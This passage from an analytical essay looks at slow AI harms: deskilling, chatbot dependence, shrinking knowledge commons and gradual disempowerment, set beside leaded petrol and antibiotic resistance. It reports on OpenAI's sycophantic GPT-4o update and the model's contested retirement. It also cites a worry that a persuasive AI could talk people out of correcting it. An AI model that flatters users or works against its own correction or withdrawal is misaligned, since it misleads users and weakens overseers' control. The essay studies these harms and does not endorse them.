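AI would also have to be the cause of any fall in junior hiring. Employers hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive, or when they hired too many a few years earlier. The evidence that AI was responsible would be stronger if companies that adopted it cut junior posts but not senior ones, while similar companies without it cut neither. Enrolment in computing degrees is even harder to interpret, because students must guess which jobs will exist when they graduate. News about AI could put them off even if AI had not yet replaced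 anyone. A shortage of programmers might then raise wages and attract students back, provided that employers still needed human programmers.

### Signs that a loss has become permanent

Whether people can recover a skill in practice depends partly on whether they can do without it for as long as retraining takes. The US Navy could wait an extra year for refurbished warheads, though the delay caused logistical problems, but a hospital could not wait a year for someone to learn to treat emergencies. Restoring a service also means training enough people to run it, which may take much longer than training one.

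The number of remaining teachers affects recovery time, but perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose each teacher can train two people at once, training takes five years, and the new experts then teach as well. If nobody retires, the number of experts triples every five years. A country starting with 100 teachers would have 900 experts after ten years, while one starting with ten would have 810 after twenty years. Losing 90% of the teachers would therefore only about double the recovery time, whereas losing all of them would force the country to rediscover the skill. The teachers' ages also matter, since ten teachers who were all about to retire might not finish training even one group.

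An AI outage would show how much people can still do unaided. If a hospital's AI failed for a day and its doctors read scans almost as quickly and accurately as usual, they would still have the skill. If most of them couldn't, the few who could would be needed to treat patients and retrain their colleagues at the same time. But doing badly that day wouldn't prove that the doctors had lost the skill permanently, because they might recover it after a month's practice.

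A skill is probably impractical to recover only if the work fails without AI, retraining would take longer than people can wait, and too few teachers remain to speed it up. Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the learning experiments come close to showing that a skill has reached this point.

### Skills that people no longer need

Many skills can be lost without much harm. Few people can shoe a horse, and most don't need to. Losing knowledge can even be useful. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament harder to reverse. In their letter on the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilot. They see no inherent harm in doctors handing over a task, as long as hospitals preserve the abilities needed when the AI is absent or wrong, for instance by having doctors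 regularly work without it.

Outcomes matter more than skills for their own sake. If doctors using AI found more cancers than doctors ever had without it, most patients would gladly accept some loss of skill. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summed up this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified", then replied that a biased AI system could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

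That reply applies wherever people have to check an AI system's work, because checking often takes the same skill as doing the work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group fell furthest behind on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers need this skill to catch an AI system's mistakes. They may also be practicing it less. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers said that with AI they were less likely to step through code line by line or to review other developers' code.

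Some checks need much less expertise. A shopkeeper who can't do long division can still notice that a bill for three apples shouldn't come to £400, and an automatic test can show that a program gives the wrong answer. People can safely lose more of the original skill here. Other errors have no obvious sign. In another letter on the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors who look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps may miss growths that it doesn't mark. The screen would look as it does for a healthy patient, and only a doctor who could still search unaided would know that something was wrong.

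## Dependence, shared knowledge and human influence

Researchers have tested whether the effects of using chatbots wear off by asking people to stop for two weeks. They cannot remove AI from a whole country to see whether its shared knowledge or its citizens' influence recovers, so the evidence on those harms is much more indirect.

### Signs of dependence in everyday conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude might leave people with false beliefs, make their moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. An AI model rated each risk from none to severe. In a check, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings.

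Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

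These figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers could identify actual harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret about sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs in 0.048% of conversations that people had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% that people had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

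The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. New models may have contributed. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

Users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret. User approval, which developers use in training, is therefore a poor indicator of harms that users don't notice.

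Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not see whether anyone became more dependent from month to month or recovered.

### Trials lasting several weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 adults who were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

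In the month-long trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for how they had started. The March 2025 version also reported differences between voice and text, but the revised abstract reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. That leaves only the association with heavy use. Participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all made people lonelier.

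The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has worked on trials with more informative comparisons. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that strongly encouraged a relationship with the user. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

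People rated the warmer versions as more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. They also became sadder about conversations ending, by about 2 points a week, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this combination to the early stages of dependence, in which someone wants a thing more while enjoying it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person would show it.

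Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly be an ordinary reaction to saying goodbye. The warmer versions also had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. In this trial, attachment clearly grew with exposure, but it is less clear that harm also increased.

A flattering chatbot may affect how people see their friends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. Those whose AI always agreed with them rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral AI. They spent as much time with other people as before, but became almost as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask friends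 and family. This shift appeared early and then persisted, so it looks more like a quick change than a gradual one.

People may start to depend on AI for decisions after a single conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75% said they had followed its advice. Their wellbeing had dipped slightly after the conversation, compared with people who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

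| Study | Length | Did harm grow with exposure? | Did anyone measure recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who's in Charge?* | Single conversations | Risky conversations became more common, but nobody tracked individuals | No |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Heavier users did worse, but they chose their own level of use | None reported |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Sadness at parting grew; wellbeing showed no clear harm | None reported |
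| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | The preference for AI advice appeared early and persisted | None reported |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 1 conversation | Not tested | Yes: a small dip in wellbeing disappeared |

### A year of use

A few observational studies have followed people for about a year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start tended to keep doing so and to use it more for companionship. People with heavier use at the follow-up reported lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with others in person.

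The associations were small, and more than 60% of the original group did not take part again. Once Zhang and colleagues accounted for how much people used the app at the end of the year, use at the beginning no longer predicted wellbeing. This is mildly reassuring, because if heavy use did lasting damage, people who had since cut down should still have shown some sign of it. However, people who manage to cut down may have been better off to begin with.

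Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Their results suggest that lonely people who turn to chatbots may end up lonelier, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. If that loneliness leads them back to chatbots, the harm could accumulate even if the chatbot stays the same.

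Short trials may miss problems that take longer to develop. In a 2024 experiment, people who spent five weeks using AI for social and emotional purposes showed no measurable rise in dependence. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, contacted 114 of the participants a year later. Those who had been more strongly motivated to use AI, for whatever reason, reported more trouble controlling their use. What they used AI for mattered more than how often they used it, and emotional purposes were the most worrying. But Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the one-year follow-up, so they could show who was more likely to have a problem but not whether problems had grown.

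### What happens when people stop

The best evidence on recovery comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other.

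Loneliness fell further in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in this group also met more people face to face, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Their general mood did not change.

Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was still there, at 0.16 standard deviations. But only 442 people answered that survey. Those who had taken the longer break also said they were still using AI less, which may explain why the benefit lasted.

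Both sides of the dispute can use this result. It suggests that ordinary, practical use of AI makes people slightly lonelier, a harm that hardly anyone would notice in a single conversation. It also suggests that people can undo at least some of the harm within two weeks of stopping. Even those who had used ChatGPT longest still seemed able to recover. They benefited most from stopping, as one would expect if the harm had accumulated, although they may differ from newer users in other ways.

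Stopping may be harder for people who are closely attached to an AI character. *Beyond Her* (2026), which examines role-play companions, reports that users with mild distress tended to feel better on the day they used one and worse afterwards. During Character.AI outages, negative posts rose sharply in a Reddit community for the app, and some users described withdrawal symptoms, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. People who post during an outage are probably among the most attached, so this is weak evidence about typical users. It is also unclear how long the distress lasts.

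### Fewer questions in public

A chatbot's answer helps the one person who asked, while an answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, stays online for anyone with the same problem. It also becomes training material for AI models. Sites like this form a knowledge commons, a stock of information that many people contribute to and everyone can use.

Programmers posted 108,563 new questions on Stack Overflow in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 25,566 in December 2024, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026). That is a fall of 76.5%, though the paper says AI accelerated the site's decline and was not its only cause. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites an estimate by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, with the largest drops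 in posts about the most popular programming languages.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) compares questions from the two years before ChatGPT with those from the three years after, and finds the decline concentrated in easier topics that already had plenty of material. The site may therefore have lost its least valuable questions, since another question about sorting a list adds very little. But today's easy questions have answers because people once asked them in public. If a new programming tool appears next year and everyone asks a chatbot about it privately, there may be no public answers to learn from.

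The collapse at Stack Overflow is not typical of every site where people help one another. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in the kinds of community where a chatbot could most easily have answered the questions. This may be because people go to Reddit partly for the company.

Wikipedia faces a related problem, because people who read an AI summary of an article may never visit the site. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from its readers, so fewer views could mean fewer of both, even though the drop does not itself make the articles worse.

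AI may also make what people write more alike. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, published in *Science Advances* in 2024, some people could get ideas from GPT-4 before writing a very short story. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative on average, but those stories resembled one another more than the unaided ones did. The experiment doesn't show whether variety keeps shrinking as people continue to use AI, or whether it would recover if they stopped.

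### How a smaller commons could feed back

The damage might be slow to appear. Suppose a site holds 1,000 useful answers. Each year a fifth of them go out of date, and members write 200 new ones, just enough to replace them. Then most members switch to chatbots, and new answers drop to 50 a year.

| Years after the drop | New answers a year | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50 | 1,000 |
| **1** | 50 | 850 |
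| **2** | 50 | 730 |
| **5** | 50 | 496 |
| **Eventually** | 50 | 250 |

A year after contributions fall by 75%, the site has lost only 15% of its useful answers, so a chatbot trained on it would still seem reliable. If members returned after five years and again wrote 200 answers a year, the site would need another eight years to get back above 900. Recovery would be slow, but the loss would be permanent only if the members never came back. They might not come back, since experts have little reason to visit a site where nobody asks questions.

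AI models could also get worse if they learn increasingly from text that other models wrote. Suppose one answer in 1,000 describes a rare fault. If an old model writes 1,000 answers with the same frequencies, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none mentions the fault. In that case, a new model trained only on those answers could not learn about it. Researchers call the result of many such rounds "model collapse". The loss is permanent only if nobody adds human writing or new observations, and developers can keep using older human text.

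*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) combines this loop with Rogers' paradox, an idea from the study of how people learn from one another. Copying an answer takes less effort than working it out yourself, but the answer may be outdated. As more people copy, fewer keep the answers current, so copying becomes less useful until it is no better than working the answer out yourself.

The paradox is self-limiting, because once copied answers are bad enough, some people should go back to working things out themselves. But they have to notice that the answers are bad and have the skills to do better, and both are harder if people have stopped practising.

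*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) appraises a prominent model of "knowledge collapse", in which AI agents replace human effort but do not replenish the knowledge it used to produce. In the model, collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort as AI improves, which its creators did not measure. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, which the paper considers increasingly hard to defend. The paper still treats the risk as real and recommends investing in institutions that collect and check human knowledge. Such models are useful for showing what to measure, but they are not evidence that a collapse has begun.

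### Proxies for human influence

Gradual disempowerment is even harder to measure, because no statistic directly measures how much influence people have. Kulveit and colleagues proposed several indicators in 2025, and economists already track the share of a country's income that goes to workers. Any of these measures could change while human influence stayed the same.

| Indicator | What a change might mean | Why it is a weak proxy |
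|---|---|---|
| **Labour's share of income falls** | The economy needs workers less | Rents, market power and the business cycle also affect it, and people who earn less can still vote |
| **AI makes more public decisions** | Officials have given up their judgement | A simple count treats a parking permit like a prison sentence |
| **AI makes more major corporate decisions** | Executives have less control | Companies seldom disclose this, and owners may be able to replace the system |
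| **Humans create less of the popular media** | Culture depends less on people | Someone may have directed the AI closely |
| **Legislation becomes more complex** | Fewer people understand the law | Laws can grow complicated without AI, and AI can help explain them |

The share of public decisions delegated to AI seems the most promising of these measures, but it could overstate or understate the loss of human influence. Two ministries might each let AI decide 80% of benefit claims. If staff at the first review appeals, overturn bad decisions and have the software changed, while staff at the second approve whatever the software recommends, claimants have far more influence over the first despite the identical share. A third ministry might report that humans make every decision because an official signs each one without reading it.

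*Who's in Charge?* mentions evidence that members of Britain's House of Commons use AI to help write speeches. This evidence doesn't show whether the members' opinions have changed, and politicians relied on human speechwriters long before AI.

The analysis of Claude conversations comes closest to directly measuring people handing over their judgement, but Sharma and his colleagues distinguish what they measured from gradual disempowerment, which they describe as more permanent and structural. Someone can let a chatbot write a message to a partner without losing a job or a vote, and a well-informed person who never uses AI could still lose influence because an employer or a government no longer needs people.

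### How far the evidence goes

The grades below are judgements about the studies in this section. "Accumulation" means that the harm grew with time or exposure, and "irreversibility" means that people could not repair the harm after its cause stopped.

| | Harm shown | Accumulation shown | Irreversibility shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dependence** | Yes, but small on average: randomised trials found effects on loneliness and social satisfaction | Partly: attachment grew over four weeks, but the evidence on wellbeing is mixed | No: loneliness fell when people stopped |
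| **Shared knowledge** | Partly: Stack Overflow shrank, but nobody has shown that programmers know less | Partly: the decline lasted for years there, but Reddit had no similar fall | No: only in models that depend on untested assumptions |
| **Human influence** | No | No: the proxies track the use of AI better than the loss of influence | No |

The right-hand column reflects a shortage of tests as well as reassuring results. Zhao and colleagues studied people who agreed to take a two-week break from AI, most of whom used it for practical tasks. Someone who has relied on an AI companion for years and has few friends left might recover much more slowly.

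## Whether slow harms are noticed and corrected in time

The developers' case for testing fast harms first assumes that society will have time to correct the slow ones. To correct a slow harm, people have to notice that something has got worse, attribute it to a cause, decide to act, and then stop the cause and repair the damage. Each step adds delay, so even an early warning can come too late, as in the earlier model of accumulating harm.

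### An update withdrawn within days

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and they finished about 24 hours later, roughly five days after the release began, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

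This case supports the developers' view that some problems are found only in use. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the few users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and OpenAI thinks that together they may have caused the problem.

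After the mistake, OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely. That promise weakens the argument that a rule needs a measurable trigger to stop a release.

However, the change was easy to notice because it was sudden, and users could compare Friday's answers with Wednesday's. If the flattery had grown by the same amount over two years, there would have been no sudden change to notice. The version OpenAI restored was still sycophantic, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. OpenAI had removed the latest increase but left the earlier flattery in place, as can happen when each version is judged against the one before it.

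### A model with defenders

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the old model from ChatGPT. By then, the press had reported on users who developed delusions, and OpenAI said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. Users protested within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Posts that described the loss of choice in coercive terms were more likely to mention users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the typical user.

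*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Mowshowitz had worried that a persuasive AI system could talk people out of correcting it. In this case, no persuasion was needed because people's attachment to the model already made it harder to withdraw. If attachment grows with use, waiting for better evidence also makes the eventual decision to withdraw a model harder.

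But the protesters may have been right that the model helped them. One of them, Brandon Estrella, says it talked him out of a suicide attempt. GPT-4o's habit of mirroring and encouraging people seems to have helped some users and harmed others. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied 61,846 posts from the campaign and argues that companies should consider users' experience when they change or retire a model. That seems reasonable, although users whose delusions the model encouraged are unlikely to report them as a harm.

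The dispute continued long after the August protest.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| **May 2024** | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| **April 2025** | OpenAI releases and withdraws the flattering update |
| **August 2025** | OpenAI removes GPT-4o, then restores it for paying users |
| **September 2025** | OpenAI confirms that it may switch emotional conversations to another model, whichever one the user chose |
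| **October 2025** | Sam Altman, its chief executive, says GPT-4o harms some users but promises to keep it for paying adults for now |
| **January 2026** | OpenAI gives about two weeks' notice of its retirement |
| **February 2026** | OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT |

When OpenAI (2026) announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, it said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Privately, OpenAI officials also said they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people who spoke to the Journal. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

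The protest delayed the withdrawal by about six months but didn't prevent it. Making GPT-5 the default may have made the withdrawal easier, because most users moved to newer models and fewer had a reason to object. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could have been hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers, and a list on its community forum gives 14 January 2027 as the date their access ends. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that campaigners were asking OpenAI in October 2026 to publish the model's weights. If OpenAI agreed, it could never withdraw GPT-4o again.

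### Fifty years of leaded petrol

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) collects cases in which neglecting precaution did harm, including leaded petrol. In the early 1920s, General Motors found that a lead compound stopped its engines from knocking. At a government conference in May 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. America and Europe phased out leaded petrol 50 to 70 years after his warning, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

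Sudden deaths got a much quicker response. After the compound killed five workers at one plant in the autumn of 1924, New York State banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales after the conference. A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and asked for more research. The government never did that research, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the studies.

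One health official argued that 27 months of public use of leaded gasoline would have revealed any poisoning. AI developers make a similar assumption when they rely on learning from use. The assumption failed for lead because people were looking for deaths and obvious illness, while the main harm was to children's minds. In 1979, Needleman linked the lead in children's milk teeth to an average loss of about 5 IQ points. Across a population, a loss of that size would roughly double the number of children with severe intellectual disabilities, though the industry called it small.

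Researchers failed to attribute harm to leaded gasoline because they had no unexposed people to compare with. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading scientist, compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same factory. When he found lead in both groups, he concluded that it was natural and therefore harmless. He then found it in Mexican farmers too. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that everyone was contaminated. He and his colleagues showed that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

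Research on AI could run into the same problem. If almost every student uses a chatbot, a study comparing heavy users with light users will miss any harm that both groups share. People who avoid chatbots altogether would be unusual in other ways, so they might not make a good comparison group either.

The decision to act came partly from a change in commercial interests. General Motors sold its stake in the lead business in 1962. In 1970, it announced that it would fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to meet new air pollution rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in gasoline in 1973 and defeated the industry's challenge in court.

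Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%. But the harm to children who had already absorbed lead was mostly permanent. Society could protect the next generation, but each year of delay harmed more children for life. This differs from a dying language, where individuals could recover but the community might not.

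Needleman did some of the research and the industry attacked him for it, so he is not a neutral historian. A collection of neglected warnings also can't show how often such warnings turn out to be wrong. The case shows that correction can take half a century, but it doesn't show that correction usually takes that long.

### When removing the cause changes little

Antibiotic resistance is a slow harm whose cause is well understood. Each course of treatment kills susceptible bacteria and leaves more room for resistant ones. The obvious remedy is to use less of the drug. Kronoberg County in Sweden tried this with trimethoprim, a common treatment for urinary infections, and cut use of the drug by 85% from October 2004 to September 2006.

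Cutting use of the antibiotic trimethoprim in Kronoberg had a "marginal" effect on resistance, according to Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues (2010) in *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Resistance fell slightly there and rose slightly in a neighbouring county that had made no such cut. The review *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)* describes an even more discouraging case in Britain, where use of sulfonamides, another group of antibiotics, fell by 97% between 1991 and 1999, but resistance in London rose from 39.2% to 45.8%.

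Brolund and colleagues give two reasons for the result in Kronoberg. Trimethoprim-resistant bacteria seem to compete almost as well as susceptible ones when the drug is absent. Many of them also resist other antibiotics. For example, 78% of the trimethoprim-resistant *E. coli* also resisted ampicillin, so ampicillin use would still have favoured them.

Drug resistance can fall quickly when it puts the bacteria or parasites that have it at a disadvantage. Pennings (2026) collects examples in *Drug resistance reversal*. After Denmark banned the antibiotic avoparcin on farms in 1995, resistance in one kind of bacteria from chickens fell from around 75% to 40% the next year and 20% the year after. In Vietnam, more than 80% of malaria parasites resisted the drug piperaquine, but almost none did a year and a half after doctors switched to another treatment. Pennings deliberately concentrates on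 successes, so the examples show that resistance can be reversed but not how often that happens.

In the earlier model of accumulating harm, these differences would appear in *d*, the fraction of harm repaired each period. *d* was high in Denmark and very low in Kronoberg, even though Kronoberg cut the cause drastically. Two years in Kronoberg may also have been too short to see a slow recovery. In England, a sustained reduction in trimethoprim use from 2015 to 2023 lowered resistance, but very slowly.

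For AI, the equivalent question is what would push people or institutions back towards their earlier state. Lonely people often want company, which may be why loneliness fell when ChatGPT users took a two-week break. A hospital that has to treat patients during AI outages has a reason to retrain its doctors. But if a town's newspaper has closed and its residents are content with AI summaries, switching off the AI would not bring the reporters back. Even when a company tries to correct a harm, for example by making its chatbot less flattering, users may move to a rival that still flatters them.

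### What the corrected cases had in common

| | Notice | Attribute | Decide | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o's flattering update** | 3 days | Easy: OpenAI had just changed the model | Within a day | Model restored in about a day; lasting effects on users unknown |
| **GPT-4o itself** | Public concern by summer 2025 | Disputed in court | Removed in August 2025, restored, then retired in February 2026 | Gone from ChatGPT; lasting effects on users unknown |
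| **Leaded petrol** | Experts warned in the 1920s, but most of the harm went unseen for decades | 1960s and 1970s | 1973 in the United States | Blood lead fell within years; children's injuries mostly permanent |
| **Trimethoprim in Kronoberg** | Routine laboratory tests | Well understood | 2004 | Very little after two years |

The flattering update had almost every feature that makes a harm easy to notice and correct. The change was abrupt, nobody had used the update long enough to miss it, and OpenAI alone controlled it and still had the previous version. OpenAI also controlled GPT-4o itself, but users had built habits and relationships around that model, and people inside OpenAI said it had helped the company gain users. Kronoberg shows that even prompt agreement on the cause and a determined response may not be enough.

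People also act faster when they can identify a victim. In October 2024, a mother sued Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. A year later, California's governor signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts. That is quick for legislation, but like New York's ban on leaded petrol, it followed the death of an identifiable person. A slight rise in loneliness among millions of users has no identifiable victim, although SB 243 may help a little, because it also requires chatbots to remind children to take breaks.

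Of the four slow harms, manipulation by one company's model most resembles the flattering update, since the company could retrain the model and the shift in opinion would probably fade. Deskilling looks more like leaded petrol, because businesses save money at once, the damage appears years later, and those businesses have a reason to defend the practice. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to correct, because the people who wanted to reverse it would be losing the influence they needed.

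### Does AI's pace leave more time or less?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can quickly remove the cause of a harm. OpenAI changed GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, whereas leaded petrol disappeared gradually as drivers replaced their cars. Companies also have records of how people use their models, which might help them notice a problem sooner than health officials noticed the harms of lead.

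Research takes longer, and its findings may come after the model has been replaced. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so a one-year study that began three months after its release would have ended just as GPT-5 replaced it. Lai's paper on the August 2025 protest was for a conference in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired the model. A company can reply that such findings concern a model it no longer offers, but that reply is weak if the cause carries over to later models, as it might if developers keep training on what users like. OpenAI thinks that training on thumbs-up ratings probably made its April 2025 update more flattering, and other companies could make the same mistake.

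People don't recover from slow harms any faster when AI models get faster. Training an expert may still take ten years, though AI tutors might shorten that somewhat, and a new newspaper still has to earn its readers' trust. But if companies adopt AI in five years instead of twenty, a profession could lose its beginners before anyone has followed one group of them through their full training.

AI's pace therefore probably helps with harms that a company can fix by changing its model, if the company wants to. It probably leaves less time to notice and correct lost skills and weakened institutions, because these harms can build up faster while gathering evidence and repairing the damage take almost as long as before.

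## Cumulative effects assessment in environmental law

Environmental regulators have dealt with slow, cumulative harms for decades. A marsh can disappear through hundreds of small permits, each for a road or a jetty, without any official deciding to drain it. In San Francisco Bay, the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the delta, according to *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook from the White House Council on Environmental Quality. Several countries therefore require cumulative effects assessment, which adds up everything that harms a marsh, a river or a community instead of judging each project alone.

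The best-known version of cumulative effects assessment comes from the United States, where the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as licensing a dam. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations requiring agencies to include cumulative impacts, defined as the impact of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carries them out. *Cumulative impact* (2010), the definition as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, adds that these impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over time.

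### How an assessment works

The handbook's eleven steps amount to six tasks. Duinker and Greig's *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* gives a hypothetical example of why they are necessary. One project takes 40% of a river's flow and another would take 35%, but the fish can tolerate withdrawals of only up to 70%. The table uses these figures and adds a town that also plans to draw water.

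| Task | On the river |
|---|---|
| **Choose what to protect** | The fish population |
| **Set boundaries in space and time** | All the water the fish use, including their spawning grounds, for the next 20 years |
| **Fix a baseline** | The natural flow in the dry season, counted as 100% |
| **Add past, present and foreseeable actions** | A factory takes 40%, a proposed power plant would take 35%, and the town expects to take 5% within ten years: 80% in total |
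| **Compare with a threshold** | The total is above 70%, so the fish would suffer |
| **Monitor** | Measure the flow and count the fish every year, and reduce withdrawals if the predictions were wrong |

An agency that studied each project separately would correctly find that no single withdrawal affects the fish, and would approve all three. This makes the river a harder case than Glover's bandits, who each took a fraction of every lunch. The first 70% withdrawn does no damage, and the harm can be seen only by adding up the withdrawals.

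The second task causes a lot of trouble in practice. If the boundaries are too wide, the study becomes unmanageable, and if they are too narrow, it misses the harm. The Council on Environmental Quality advises agencies to base the boundaries on the resource they are protecting rather than on county lines. In its example, a power company wants to build near a trout stream. The agency should count an existing mine and a planned logging operation, because both affect the trout's spawning area. It can leave out a nearby farm, whose sediment enters the water further downstream.

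Deciding which future actions to count is also difficult. An agency that counts only funded projects will miss many that go ahead, but one that counts every proposal ever considered will exaggerate the harm. The handbook suggests writing several scenarios with different assumptions. It also warns that effects don't always add up as neatly as withdrawals do, because they can partly cancel out or multiply. For example, fertiliser and warm water together can cause an algal bloom that uses up more of a river's oxygen than the two would separately.

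Often nobody knows the threshold. In that case, the Council recommends comparing the total with a national, regional or community goal.

### American law since 2020

The 1978 definition lasted for more than forty years and then changed repeatedly.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| **July 2020** | The Council repeals the definition of cumulative impact |
| **April 2022** | The Council restores cumulative effects |
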